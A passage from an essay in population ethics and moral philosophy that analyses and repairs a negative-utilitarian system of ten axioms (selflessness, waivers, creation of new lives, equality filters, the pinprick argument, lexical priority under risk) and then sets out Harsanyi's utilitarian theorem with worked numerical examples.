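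The stranger and Mia can agree on every fact and every axiom and still disagree about what is best. Many moral theories similarly permit people to make sacrifices that nobody else may impose on them. Selflessness goes further and requires the sacrifice. Handing the decision to Ann would spare Mia the move, but the axiom also applies to handing it over, because that is itself an act of Mia's.

Two people who both obey the axiom can both end up worse off. If each has a lifetime total of −5 and can give up 3 units to spare the other 1, each must ignore their own loss and make the sacrifice. Both end up at −5 − 3 + 1 = −7. Obeying the axiom therefore raises total suffering from 10 to 14, even though the system puts reducing suffering first.

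Joint decisions are also a problem because the paper refers only to a single decision maker. If Mia, Ann and Ben decide together and the axiom removes them all, only the child is left, and Creation sets the child to zero, so all three options would tie.

### Waiving welfare

Communicated Selflessness lets other people be selfless too. Anyone who can communicate with the decision maker, directly or indirectly, may ask to have a positive amount added to their welfare under every option. In Alexander's example, one option gives a being −1 happiness-years and several other beings 2 each. The first being's suffering rules this option out. If that being asks to have one happiness-year added, its welfare counts as 0 and the option wins.

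The axiom is part of Alexander's reply to the Pinprick Argument, the objection that under negative utilitarianism even a tiny amount of suffering can outweigh any amount of happiness for others. Alexander takes the argument from a 2013 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Knutsson (2016) criticises for making strong claims without enough caveats or references to work that challenges them. Inconsequence deals with pinpricks in lives with a positive total. When the victim's total is zero or below, Alexander expects that they would usually volunteer if the gain to others is overwhelming. That may be true of generous adults, but an infant or an animal cannot volunteer, and one adult who refuses can still block a benefit to billions.

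He also claims that nobody can abuse the axiom for their own benefit, but omits the proof because of its length. For the filter against suffering, a short proof is enough. Say that Ben waives an amount *w*. The effect on an option's total suffering depends on how well off he would be under that option:

| Ben's welfare before the waiver | How far the waiver lowers total suffering |
|---|---|
| −*w* or lower | by *w* |
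| between −*w* and 0 | by the whole of Ben's suffering |
| 0 or higher | not at all |

The waiver reduces total suffering at least as much when Ben's welfare is low as when it is high. Suppose the filter selects option A before the waiver and option B after it. B had at least as much suffering as A before the waiver and has less afterwards, so the waiver must have lowered B's total by more than A's. According to the table, this can happen only if Ben is worse off under B, so he cannot gain by making the filter switch from A to B.

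The last axiom in the list maximises the sum. A waiver adds *w* to every option's sum, so the ranking stays the same. The two equality axioms, which decide between options that tie on suffering, count beings and compare individual totals, so the argument about total suffering does not apply to them. Alexander's claim about the whole system remains unproved until someone supplies an argument that covers them. If several people waive at once, the same reasoning shows only that at least one of them ends up worse off, and another may gain.

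Even if nobody can profit from their own waiver, it can hurt people who waived nothing. Take two options for Ben, Ann and a third friend, Dev:

| Option | Ben | Ann | Dev | Total suffering | Total after Ben waives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | −3 | −2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Ben's offer changes the verdict from A to B. He agreed to his own 3 units of suffering, but Ann has to bear 2 that she never agreed to. The suffering people actually experience rises from 4 to 5.

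The decision maker may refuse a waiver. This could protect Ann, but the paper gives no rule for when to refuse, so two people could apply the ten axioms to the same facts and get different answers. In Mia's case, total suffering without Ben's waiver would be 3, 1 and 4, and she should still move near him.

### Pregnancy

Potential Consciousness concerns a living organism that is developing into a conscious one, such as a foetus. Alexander multiplies its predicted total by the probability that it will complete its development. He calls this an intermediate position on abortion and does not expect every reader to agree. People with pro-life or pro-choice views can modify the axiom, presumably by replacing the probability with 1 or 0.

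Multiplying the predicted total by the chance of survival is reasonable if the prediction assumes that the foetus survives. A life worth 50 with a 0.8 chance of survival then counts as 40. If the prediction already accounts for the risk of miscarriage, it is 40 to begin with, and multiplying by 0.8 again wrongly gives 32. The paper does not specify which prediction to use.

It is also unclear how Creation then applies to the foetus. Creation applies to any conscious being that comes into existence as a result of one of the options, and sets a positive total to zero. Alexander treats birth as a point at which an organism may become conscious in his sense, so a foetus would seem to qualify as a new being if the pregnancy continues, and its total of 40 would become 0.

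Mia is pregnant and deciding whether to continue the pregnancy. Her choice affects only her and the foetus. Selflessness excludes her own welfare from the calculation, however hard the pregnancy would be for her. If the foetus's welfare of 40 counts, continuing scores 40 and ending the pregnancy scores 0, so she must continue. If Creation turns the 40 into 0, the options tie and she may do either. Whether the system forbids or permits abortion in this case therefore depends on which reading is correct.

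Both readings have some support in the paper. Alexander writes that the foetus has the moral value of another conscious being multiplied by its probability of survival, which suggests that the 40 should stand. But Creation has no exception for beings already developing when the decision arose. If it applies to them, the probability makes no difference for a foetus with a happy life ahead of it, and Potential Consciousness matters only for lives that will be miserable. That would hardly be an intermediate position, so he probably meant to exempt the foetus, but a programmer would have to add the exemption.

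### New lives and the Repugnant Conclusion

Alexander's creation axiom keeps a new being's total if it is negative and replaces it with zero if it is positive. The axiom rests on two common intuitions. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a button that would bring a man into existence for 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it is clearly wrong, yet many people see no duty to press a similar button that would create someone happy. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

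He does so mainly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit named in 1984. Ten billion people with excellent lives of 50 happiness-years each have a total of 500 billion. A trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of 1,000 billion, so classical utilitarianism ranks the trillion higher. However large and happy a population is, classical utilitarianism ranks some larger population of barely good lives above it. Parfit found this unacceptable, and many philosophers agree.

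Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, shows that two premises are enough to produce the conclusion: a life that is good for the person living it adds value to the population, and enough equally good lives of any such kind can make a population better than any given alternative. Creation rejects the first premise. If the ten billion already exist, and the alternative would reduce them to 1 each while adding 990 billion newcomers, the newcomers' welfare isn't counted. The existing people's welfare totals 500 billion without the newcomers and 10 billion with them, so the system selects the smaller, happier population.

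But if everybody in both populations is new, all the totals become zero, and the trillion tie with the ten billion instead of ranking above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* considers a related view that disregards people who exist in only one of the outcomes. That view has the same problem when the two populations contain different people, and the encyclopedia calls this "not a very satisfactory solution".

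The tie also appears on a smaller scale. Greaves reports an objection by the philosopher John Broome to the idea that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Suppose one could add the same person with a welfare of either 5 or 100. If each addition is exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions are exactly as good as each other, but 100 is clearly better than 5. Creation makes the two additions equally good because it replaces both figures with zero. In Mia's decision, the child would have a welfare of 6 near Ben and 3 near Ann, but the adjusted table shows no difference, and it would still show none if the 6 were raised to 60.

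The indifference remains even when the child is certain to exist. In Alexander's illustration, the new being exists under both options, and the axiom still leaves out its happiness. Parents who have firmly decided to conceive a child would have no reason, for the child's sake, to prefer a home where it would thrive to one where its life would be barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Parfit's cases, in which a woman who conceives now will have a child with a permanent disability, but if she waits a few months she will have a different child without one. Parfit thinks she should wait. Under Creation, both children score zero as long as their lives are worth living, so only the effects on other people could give her a reason to wait.

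Bad lives keep their full weight, which has drastic effects over a large population. Suppose a country expects a million births, and 999,999 of the children will have wonderful lives while one will have a total of −1. After Creation rewrites the outcomes, the whole generation counts as −1 and having no children counts as 0. The filter against suffering therefore recommends that nobody have children, unless childlessness would push the totals of existing people below zero by more than 1 unit altogether. This holds however happy the other 999,999 lives would be. Alexander acknowledges that his axiom favours the happiness of existing beings and the reduction of suffering in future generations, but he does not mention that these two priorities together can count against having any future generations.

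Alexander hoped that later research would establish how far the public agrees with his axioms, and there is evidence against public agreement with Creation. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than morally neutral. The whole project involved nine experiments and 5,776 participants. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the finding because he expects people's answers to depend heavily on which populations they can choose between. For example, they might be more inclined to ignore happy new lives when doing so avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The results make it harder to present Creation as ordinary moral intuition, but they do not refute it.

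Some philosophers reject the intuition. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, thinks that creating someone who will have a wonderful life does something significant and worthwhile for that person. Others try to keep the intuition without being indifferent between 6 and 3. One way is to count a new being's happiness only if that being will exist whichever option the agent chooses. If Mia has already ruled out staying, the child exists under both remaining options, so the 6 and the 3 count and moving near Ben is better for the child. But if staying is still possible, the child's happiness doesn't count. Greaves objects that a comparison between two options should not depend on whether a third is available.

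Another way is to count how far each person falls short of the best life they could have had. Moving near Ann would harm the child by 3, because the child could have had 6. Moving near Ben would not harm the child, and neither would staying, since a child who never exists suffers no harm. This gives the child's welfare some weight without creating a duty to have children. But it also makes staying childless better, as far as the child is concerned, than giving the child a good life of 3, merely because a life of 6 was possible.

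## Alexander's ten axioms: the four that eliminate options

After the six adjusting axioms have changed the outcomes, the four filters eliminate options, and any option that survives all four counts as moral. In Mia's decision, the filter against suffering left only the move near Ben, so the other three eliminated nothing. They matter only when options tie exactly on suffering. Since totals can be fractions, this will seldom happen unless the tied options contain no suffering.

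### The four standards and their order

An outcome can be written as a list of each person's total, so (4, −2, 0) means that Ana has 4, Ben −2 and Cleo 0. The first filter, Negative Utilitarianism, ignores positive totals, so (4, −2, 0) and (90, −2, 90) tie. Negative Equality, Positive Equality and the Axiom of Utilitarianism then act as tie-breakers, in that order.

Alexander puts the two axioms about suffering first because he regards happiness as a luxury and reducing suffering as a priority. Even the distribution of suffering matters more to him than increasing happiness. If two options each contain 4 units of suffering, he uses Negative Equality to choose between them, regardless of whether one would also make a million people happy.

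Alexander ranks equality of happiness above the sum, even though an even distribution can then beat an uneven one that contains a thousand times as much happiness. He accepts this drawback rather than that of ranking the sum first, where giving one person 101 happiness-years and everyone else nothing beats giving a hundred people one each.

Alexander says the hardest priority to justify is putting the amount of suffering ahead of its distribution, which produces "probably the largest theoretical dilemma with this system". Suppose the council must choose between (−2, −2, −2) and (−5, 0, 0). Under the system, it picks the second because that option contains 5 units of suffering instead of 6, so one resident bears all of it. But the council picks (2, 2, 2) over (7, 0, 0), even though the equal shares total one unit less. He replies that suffering is so undesirable that people should share it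 only if sharing does not increase the total.

He adds that the reverse order can look worse. If Negative Equality came first, the system would rank (−50, −50, −50) above (−1, 0, 0), because more people share the suffering. But this follows only from his definition of equality. A rule that first protected whoever suffers most would rank (−1, 0, 0) higher, but it would also let a thousand people fall to −4 to save one person from −5. With a better definition, the reverse order no longer looks absurd, but the dilemma remains.

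### How Positive Equality works

People disagree about which of two uneven distributions is more equal, so Alexander defines equality by a procedure:

1. Keep the options under which the most beings have a positive total.
2. Under each of these options, pick out the beings with positive totals.
3. Keep the options under which the lowest of those positive totals is highest.
4. Find the beings whose total is the same under every remaining option.
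5. Set those beings aside and repeat from step 1.

Here is a case where it runs smoothly:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

Step 1 removes R because only two residents have a positive total under it. The lowest positive total is 1 under both P and Q, so step 3 keeps both. Cleo has that total under each option, so the procedure sets her aside. The remaining totals are 2 and 6 under P, and 4 and 3 under Q. The lower total is 2 under P and 3 under Q, so the procedure selects Q, even though Q has the smallest sum of the three options.

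The procedure can require large sacrifices for tiny gains. It ranks (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) above (100, 100, 0), even though nobody suffers under either option. Ana and Ben together give up 199.98 units to raise Cleo from neutral to barely above it.

### When nobody has the same total

Step 4 assumes that at least one being has the same total under every remaining option, which is false for the outcomes (1, 2, 9) and (3, 1, 3). All three residents have positive totals under both, and the lowest total is 1 in each. But Ana has 1 or 3, Ben has 2 or 1, and Cleo has 9 or 3, so there is nobody to set aside and the procedure stalls. Step 3 ensures that the lowest positive total is the same under each option, but that total may belong to different people.

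Two people are enough to cause a stall, as with (1, 2) and (2, 1). Alexander calls such options equivalent because they give the same totals to different beings, and he treats them as equally good. Counting a stall as a tie and letting the last axiom decide gives the right answer for this pair but causes problems in other cases.

Suppose the only options are (1, 2, 9) and (1, 3, 3). Ana has 1 under both, so step 5 sets her aside. The lower of the two remaining totals is 2 under the first option and 3 under the second, so the council should choose (1, 3, 3). Now someone also proposes (2, 1, 1). The lowest total is 1 under all three options, but no resident has the same total under all of them, so the procedure can't set anyone aside and passes all three options to the Axiom of Utilitarianism. The sums are 12, 7 and 4, so the council should now choose (1, 2, 9). Adding a proposal that the council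 rejects has changed its choice between the other two, which violates a consistency condition that choice theorists know by several names.

The patch also contradicts Alexander's claim that all the options left at the end are provably equivalent. He doesn't give the proof. If a stall counts as a tie, (1, 2, 9) and (3, 1, 8) both survive because they stall and both add up to 12, but no rearrangement of one gives the other.

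A better repair is to apply leximin to the positive totals, because it compares positions in a sorted list instead of people. Every option remaining after step 1 has the same number of positive totals. Sorted from lowest to highest, (3, 1, 3) becomes 1, 3, 3, which beats 1, 2, 9 at the second position. Options that tie at one position have the same number there, whoever it belongs to, so that number can always be set aside. The extra proposal (2, 1, 1) becomes 1, 1, 2, which loses to both of the others and no longer affects the choice between them.

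With Positive Equality repaired, the Axiom of Utilitarianism, which comes last, can never eliminate an option. Options that survive Positive Equality have the same positive totals in some order, so they contain equal happiness. They also contain equal suffering because they passed the first filter, so their sums are equal. If the Axiom of Utilitarianism came before Positive Equality, both could eliminate options, and Positive Equality would break ties between equal sums, much as Sidgwick used distribution. But the system would then prefer (7, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2), which Alexander wants to avoid.

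### Who bears the suffering

For Negative Equality, Alexander tells the reader to flip the outcomes about the horizontal axis, so that suffering becomes positive, and then follow the same five steps. But the steps do not have the same effect after the flip, because it is good for many people to be happy and bad for many people to suffer.

The options (−1, −1, −8) and (−5, −5, 0) each contain 10 units of suffering. Flipping the signs gives (1, 1, 8) and (5, 5, 0). Step 1 keeps the option in which the most beings have a positive number, which is now the one in which the most beings suffer, so it selects (−1, −1, −8). Cleo has −8 instead of 0, and under the axiom this counts as the more equal result. Alexander seems to accept this step. His illustration for suffering mirrors the one for happiness, in which the procedure discards an option with six happy beings and keeps two options with seven,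 so it discards the option with six sufferers and keeps the two with seven.

Step 3 causes a similar problem when the number of sufferers is the same. It makes the lightest burden as heavy as possible, so it selects (−2, −2, −5) over (−1, −4, −4), even though its heaviest burden is 5 rather than 4. When the total is fixed and only two people suffer, making the lighter burden heavier always makes the heavier one lighter, but with three people it may not.

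The repair is to sort the negative totals and compare the heaviest burdens first. This ranks (−5, −5, 0) above (−1, −1, −8) and (−1, −4, −4) above (−2, −2, −5). Together, the two repaired equality axioms are leximin applied to the whole outcome, since sorting from worst to best puts suffering before happiness. The four filters are then equivalent to minimising total suffering and breaking ties with leximin. Any two surviving options have the same totals in some order, which proves Alexander's claim about equivalence for the repaired system.

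The repaired system also prevents anyone from profiting from Communicated Selflessness, as long as nobody else waives at the same time. Suppose the system selects option A, and Ben would be better off under B. As already shown, his waiver lowers total suffering under A at least as much as under B. The waiver also favours A under leximin. On any finite menu, the leximin ranking can be reproduced by giving each total *x* a score of −*K*^(−*x*), with *K* large enough, and adding up the scores. The score rises ever more slowly with welfare, and Ben's total is lower under A, so adding the same amount to his total raises A's score more than B's. His waiver alone therefore cannot make B rank above A.

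### Three rules, three answers

The differences from leximin and classical utilitarianism are clearest on a menu where all three disagree:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total suffering | Worst-off | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −4 | −4 | 10 | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| Y | −5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Z | −6 | 20 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 14 |

Leximin selects X because nobody falls below −4. Alexander's order selects Y because it contains the least suffering, and classical utilitarianism selects Z. The first filter already selects Y, so neither repair changes the result.

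In the move from X to Y, Ana loses 1 unit and Ben's suffering falls by 4 units. Alexander's order ranks Y above X, while leximin does not, because Ana becomes the worst-off. In the move from Y to Z, Ana loses another unit and Ben gains 17 units of happiness. Alexander's order does not rank Z above Y, because it allows Ana's suffering to increase to reduce someone else's suffering, but not to make anyone happier. Classical utilitarianism counts both kinds of gain equally. It ranks Y below X only because Cleo loses 7 units, which cancels Ben's total gain of 7 and leaves Ana's loss.

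### The pinprick argument

The filter would still choose Y over Z if Ana's extra suffering shrank to a millionth of a unit and Ben's gain grew to a billion units. The pinprick argument relies on such cases. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy in which one resident pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, but the pleasure of smelling the rose outweighs the pain. If destroying everything good in that world and leaving its people with only muzak and potatoes would prevent the prick, a theory that gives all suffering lexical priority would require it, even though everyone, including the person pricked, would be far worse off.

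Alexander concedes that an infinitesimal amount of suffering can determine the verdict, but Inconsequence handles the example as Ord tells it, because the resident's lifetime total stays positive. Positive Equality then selects the utopia.

Inconsequence also answers what Ord considers his main argument, that negative utilitarianism can forbid things that benefit everybody. He supposes that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness. A theory that gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness must forbid this trade. Under Inconsequence, each person's total rises by 5. The repaired filters can never select an option over one that is better for every being they count, because the worse option has at least as much suffering and also loses under leximin.

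The pinprick argument still applies to lives with total happiness of zero or less. Suppose a prick lowers a person's lifetime happiness by 0.1 happiness-seconds. If their total is 1, the prick lowers it to 0.9 and the filter doesn't count it. If their total is 0, the prick lowers it to −0.1 and outweighs any amount of happiness for others, even though it hurts the same in both cases. Selflessness helps only if the person pricked is also the decision maker, and Communicated Selflessness helps only if that person volunteers.

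The traditional objection about painlessly ending everyone's life is older. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagines a ruler with a weapon that could do this to the whole human race. Under negative utilitarianism, the ruler would have a duty to use it, though Smart takes it that people would call this wicked. Alexander cites Smart's note when he gives suffering priority over happiness, but the note attacks that idea and doesn't mention a pinprick.

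Alexander's adjustments do not rule out this result. Suppose the only living person with a negative total is a child at −2, who would recover and finish life at 30. If the world continues, later generations will include some miserable lives that add up to −3. Using the weapon leaves 2 units of suffering and sparing the world leads to 3, so the ruler must use it. The future happiness of everyone now alive cannot count against this, because the first filter has already eliminated the option of sparing the world.

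His system does better with Smart's point about murder. If only suffering counts, killing people painlessly benefits them, and even stabbing them may, since it spares them future toothache and illness. Suppose a woman has 20 happiness-years behind her and 30 ahead. Her total is positive whether or not someone kills her, so the filter counts no reduction in suffering from her death. If nobody else is affected, Positive Equality ranks a total of 50 above 20, so the system rejects killing her. But if she has −10 behind her and −5 ahead, killing her reduces suffering from 15 to 10. The system then requires killing her, even against her will, unless it causes more than 5 units of suffering to others.

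### Can the priority of suffering be defended?

Ord calls the strict version of negative utilitarianism absolute and the ordered version lexical, and he describes two others. Under the lexical threshold version, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering above a certain amount. The weak version counts suffering for more than happiness, at some exchange rate. He compares the move from absolute to lexical with the move from maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person, to leximin. In both cases, the second rule breaks ties left by the first.

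Defenders often respond to the pinprick by setting a threshold. BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), written from a negative utilitarian perspective, considers the reply that a pinprick is pain but not real suffering. It finds the reply ad hoc because someone would have to say where mild pain ends and suffering begins.

Ord develops this worry into an argument using a long series of intensities, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely different from the next. If each level is only finitely many times worse than the one below, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. A similar series leads from a million people down to one, so a million people in agony is only finitely many times worse than one person's pinprick. A supporter of the threshold agrees that some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year, outweighs one pinprick. If the value of happiness can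 keep growing, some larger amount must outweigh the million people's agony.

To resist, the supporter has to accept a sudden jump somewhere. They could say that one intensity is infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, that one more pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or that extra happiness eventually stops adding a fixed amount of value. Ord finds all of these unintuitive but can imagine someone accepting one. Alexander's system also has a jump, at a lifetime total of zero rather than at any level of pain.

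The weak version has no jump. If each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, Y is worth 6 − 5*w* and Z is worth 20 − 6*w*, so Z wins if *w* is below 14 and Y wins if it is above. (X, worth 10 − 8*w*, never wins.) Ord objects that "counts more" has no clear meaning without a common unit. If the unit is how much something contributes to a person's own wellbeing, the theory again counts some trades as bad even though they are good for the person who makes them. This second problem disappears if we first add up the happiness and suffering in each life, as Alexander does, and apply the weight only to negative totals. Accepting 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness then raises a person's total, which counts as an improvement whatever the weight.

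BLTC Research also argues that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection. Suppose the world's happiness and suffering are exactly balanced. With one more pinprick, suffering would outweigh happiness, and a classical utilitarian who could painlessly end the world would have to do so. Trivial pains can therefore decide momentous questions under either theory. But by the classical standard, the two options here are almost equally good, so choosing wrongly makes things worse by only one pinprick. In the utopia, preventing the pinprick destroys an enormous amount of happiness that has value even under the lexical version.

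*The Pinprick Argument* also replies that the horrors people actually experience, not pinpricks, motivate the theory. It doubts that intuition is a reliable judge, because natural selection shaped it to spread genes rather than to find moral truths. This doubt applies equally to the intuition that suffering comes first, and is especially awkward for Alexander because he bases all ten axioms on intuition.

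Some defenders ask whether anyone would accept seventy years of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of happiness afterwards. If nobody would, perhaps no amount of happiness can outweigh such torture. Alexander cannot use this defence, because Inconsequence allows the exchange if seventy-one years at 1 follow the torture. He needs a reason that applies only to trade-offs between people. Popper's remark about pain and pleasure is a starting point, because in the fuller passage that Ord quotes it continues, "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure".

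Ord suspects that people who are drawn to such remarks may care mainly about the worse-off. To test this, he asks whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would help the wretched person, or even hesitate, you care at least partly about the worse-off rather than about suffering as such. Alexander's first filter gives priority to the wretched person, for the same reason that it gave the painkiller to the man with the headache. Despite its name, the axiom is about lives that go badly overall, and it must be defended on the grounds that such lives come first. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes the essay more broadly, arguing that it misrepresents both negative utilitarianism and Popper.

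### Small chances of suffering

So far each option has had one certain outcome. Alexander asks the decision maker to predict an outcome for each option but gives no general rule for cases where several outcomes are possible. Using only the most likely one would be reckless, because a plan with a 40 per cent chance of ruining somebody's life would count as harmless when the most likely result is that nothing goes wrong.

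The usual method is to take an average weighted by probability. Suppose plan S gives each of a billion people a total of 1. Plan T gives each of them 50, but with a one in ten million chance that one of them ends up at −1 instead. The expected suffering is 0 under S and 0.0000001 under T, so the filter removes T regardless of the extra 49 billion units of happiness. Any added chance of suffering, however small, outweighs any amount of happiness, because adding a probability *p* of an amount of suffering *s* raises expected suffering by *p* × *s*, which is above zero whenever both numbers are.

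Almost every real act has some chance of making somebody's life go badly, and two acts will hardly ever have exactly the same expected suffering. The first filter would therefore determine nearly every choice, and people would have to rank their options by differences in probability far too small to estimate.

Alexander could average each person's totals across the possible outcomes before checking for suffering, which would extend Inconsequence from times to chances. Each person's expected total under plan T is then almost exactly 50, so the plan passes the filter. But if ten people each face a one in ten chance of −40 and otherwise get 20, each has an expected total of 14. The filter again detects no suffering, even though one of the ten will probably have a dreadful life, because the average offsets that person's suffering with good outcomes they could have had but didn't.

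The difficulty affects every rule with lexical priority. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates it with the view that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. He writes an outcome's value as a pair of numbers, with deaths first and headaches second, so a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). Driving to a pharmacy for painkillers has a tiny chance of killing somebody, so its expected value is slightly negative in the first position. The drive therefore ranks below enduring any number of headaches, and the rule forbids it.

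In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three responses. Giving priority to every chance above zero leads to the paralysis just described. Giving priority only to certainties is nearly useless, since almost nothing is certain. Ignoring chances below a threshold leads to contradictory advice about combinations of acts. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and each of two independent projects has a chance of 0.9 in a million of causing suffering. The council may do either project, whether or not it does the other, but it may not do both, because together they carry a chance of about 1.8 in a million.

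Applying the threshold to whole series of acts would forbid too much. Huemer considers an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials the chance of convicting at least one innocent person will exceed it. The ban would then rule out almost any system of criminal justice in a large society.

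Smith also objects that a threshold's verdict depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which seems too risky if the threshold is one in five million. But one can also describe each poisoned pill as a separate outcome with a chance of one in ten million. Each chance is then below the threshold, so one may ignore all ten. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, instead of those that are sufficiently improbable.

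Huemer thinks the most straightforward solution is to give up lexical priority and let enough of any good outweigh any reason. A small chance of something bad then has a small weight too. If a unit of suffering counted as much as 100 units of happiness, the one in ten million chance of a life at −1 would cancel only 0.00001 units of happiness, and plan T would clearly be better. But enough happiness for Ben would then also justify any amount of suffering for Ana, and Alexander gave suffering priority to rule that out.

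## Axioms that prove a ranking: Harsanyi's theorem and the lexitarian rule

Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's balances but gave no argument for adding. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and the twentieth-century philosopher Richard Hare also took this step for granted, and the economist John Harsanyi finally argued for it.

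Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) opens by reporting that the naive idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable and comparable utilities had not withstood criticism. The economist Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with any function that fits one's value judgments. Harsanyi showed that a few premises about risk rule out every such function except a weighted sum.

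### The premises

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem concerns several rankings of the same lotteries: one for each person, by how good the lotteries are for that person, and a social ranking, by how good they are overall. Harsanyi spoke of preferences, but the mathematics is the same either way. A ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory if it has these properties:

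- **Completeness and transitivity.** Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- **Continuity.** If one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

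John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one can describe such a ranking by giving each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. Suppose the worst outcome for Ana has a utility of 0 and the best has 10. If a small park is exactly as good for her as a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, the park has a utility of 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

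Harsanyi assumed that each individual ranking and the social ranking satisfy these axioms. He linked them with a Pareto condition, under which a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for somebody. The social ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. If we also assume impartiality, the weights are equal.

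### A proof with two people

The council owns a vacant plot that matters only to Ana and Ben.

| Use of the plot | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it empty | 0 | 0 |
| Garden for Ana | 10 | 0 |
| Workshop for Ben | 0 | 10 |
| Small park | 4 | 4 |

A lottery gives a 40 per cent chance of the garden, a 40 per cent chance of the workshop and a 20 per cent chance of an empty plot. Ana's expected utility is 0.4 × 10, or 4, and so is Ben's. The lottery is exactly as good as the park for each of them, so by the Pareto condition it is exactly as good overall.

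The social ranking also satisfies the axioms, so it has its own utilities. We can set the empty plot's social utility to 0, the garden's to 10*a* and the workshop's to 10*b*. The lottery's expected social utility is then 4*a* + 4*b*, which must also be the park's social utility.

The same construction works for other outcomes, though some need an extra step. If an outcome gives Ana 7 and Ben 8, no lottery over the first three uses can match it, because the chances would total 150 per cent. But an even chance of that outcome or the empty plot has expected utilities of 3.5 and 4, which a 35 per cent chance of the garden and a 40 per cent chance of the workshop can match. Half the outcome's social utility is therefore 3.5*a* + 4*b*, so its full social utility is 7*a* + 8*b*. In general, an outcome with utilities *x* and *y* has a social utility of *ax* + *by*. The Pareto condition makes *a*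 and *b* positive. If swapping Ana's and Ben's places makes no difference, the garden is as good as the workshop, so *a* equals *b*. With both set to 1, the park scores 8 and the garden 10, so the council should give Ana the whole plot.

Anyone who finds this unfair has to reject a premise. Suppose someone scores the park at 8 and the garden and the workshop at 6 each. The lottery then scores 4.8, which breaks the Pareto condition because the lottery is as good as the park for each resident. Scoring the lottery at 8 would restore that condition but break independence, because a mixture of three outcomes that are all worse than the park would be as good as the park.

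Both ways out have defenders. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who doubt that the social ranking must satisfy the expected utility axioms. For instance, tossing a coin for the plot may seem fairer than handing it to Ana. Greaves adds that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. A coin toss between the garden and the workshop gives each resident an expected utility of 5, and so does a toss that gives both residents 10 or both nothing. Under the theorem, the two tosses are therefore equally good, even though only the second is sure to leave Ana and Ben equal.

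Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, derives part of the Pareto condition instead of assuming it. He assumes that the chances each person faces matter ethically but the correlation between different people's luck does not, and that when a decision affects only one person, society should do what is right for that person. One can then get from the park to the lottery in two steps. The first replaces Ana's certain 4 with a 40 per cent chance of 10, which is equally good for her and affects nobody else, so it is equally good for society. The second does the same for Ben. But someone who prefers the toss that leaves the residents equal already thinks correlation matters, so the derivation will not persuade them.

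### Equal weights need a common scale

The proof derived equal weights from impartiality by swapping Ana and Ben. This works only if 10 on Ana's scale is as large a benefit as 10 on Ben's, and we cannot tell this from their separate rankings. Doubling all of Ana's numbers would halve the weight *a* and leave the social ranking unchanged. Greaves therefore accepts the objection that Harsanyi established only a weighted utilitarianism.

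*Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) discusses Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens's 1999 proposal for fixing the weights, which sets everyone's worst conceivable outcome at 0 and their best at 1. But a religious believer's scale may run from hell to heaven, while an atheist's covers only earthly life. If the difference between poverty and comfort takes up half of the atheist's scale and a thousandth of the believer's, moving the atheist from poverty to comfort counts 500 times as much as doing the same for the believer. Asking people to supply their own scales would be no better, since everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

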